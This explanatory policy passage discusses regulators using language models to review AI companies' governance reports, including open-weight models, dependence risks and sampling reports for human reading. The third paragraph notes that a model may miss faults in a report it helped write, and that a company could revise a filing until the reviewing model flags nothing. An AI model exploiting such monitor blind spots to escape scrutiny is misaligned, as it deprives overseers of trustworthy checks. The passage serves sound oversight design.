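Overseers could use AI to read faster. Researchers already use language models to analyse AI policy documents in bulk, as in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). A model could compare two versions of a 100-page framework in a minute and list every promise that was dropped. It could flag where a test score in a transparency report differs from the one in a quarterly summary. A person can confirm findings like these quickly.

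Models are less reliable at judging whether a report's argument is good. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An official who asked a model whether Tarn's weapons test was well designed might get a confident but wrong answer.

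The tools would make the office newly dependent on the companies it reviews, because those companies own the strongest models. If the office used one developer's model without having its own secure copy, it would send rival companies' confidential filings to that developer's servers. If the same model had helped write a report, it might miss the same faults when reading it. A company could also revise its draft until the model flagged no problems, then file that version.

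An overseer could avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model, one anyone can download, on its own computers. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models, but that lag matters little for comparing documents. Officials could keep their exact questions secret and personally read a random tenth of the reports. In the example above, that would be six reports and about 120 hours of reading. Six reports are too few to measure how often the tool misses something, but reading them would give officials practice at noticing what a report leaves out.
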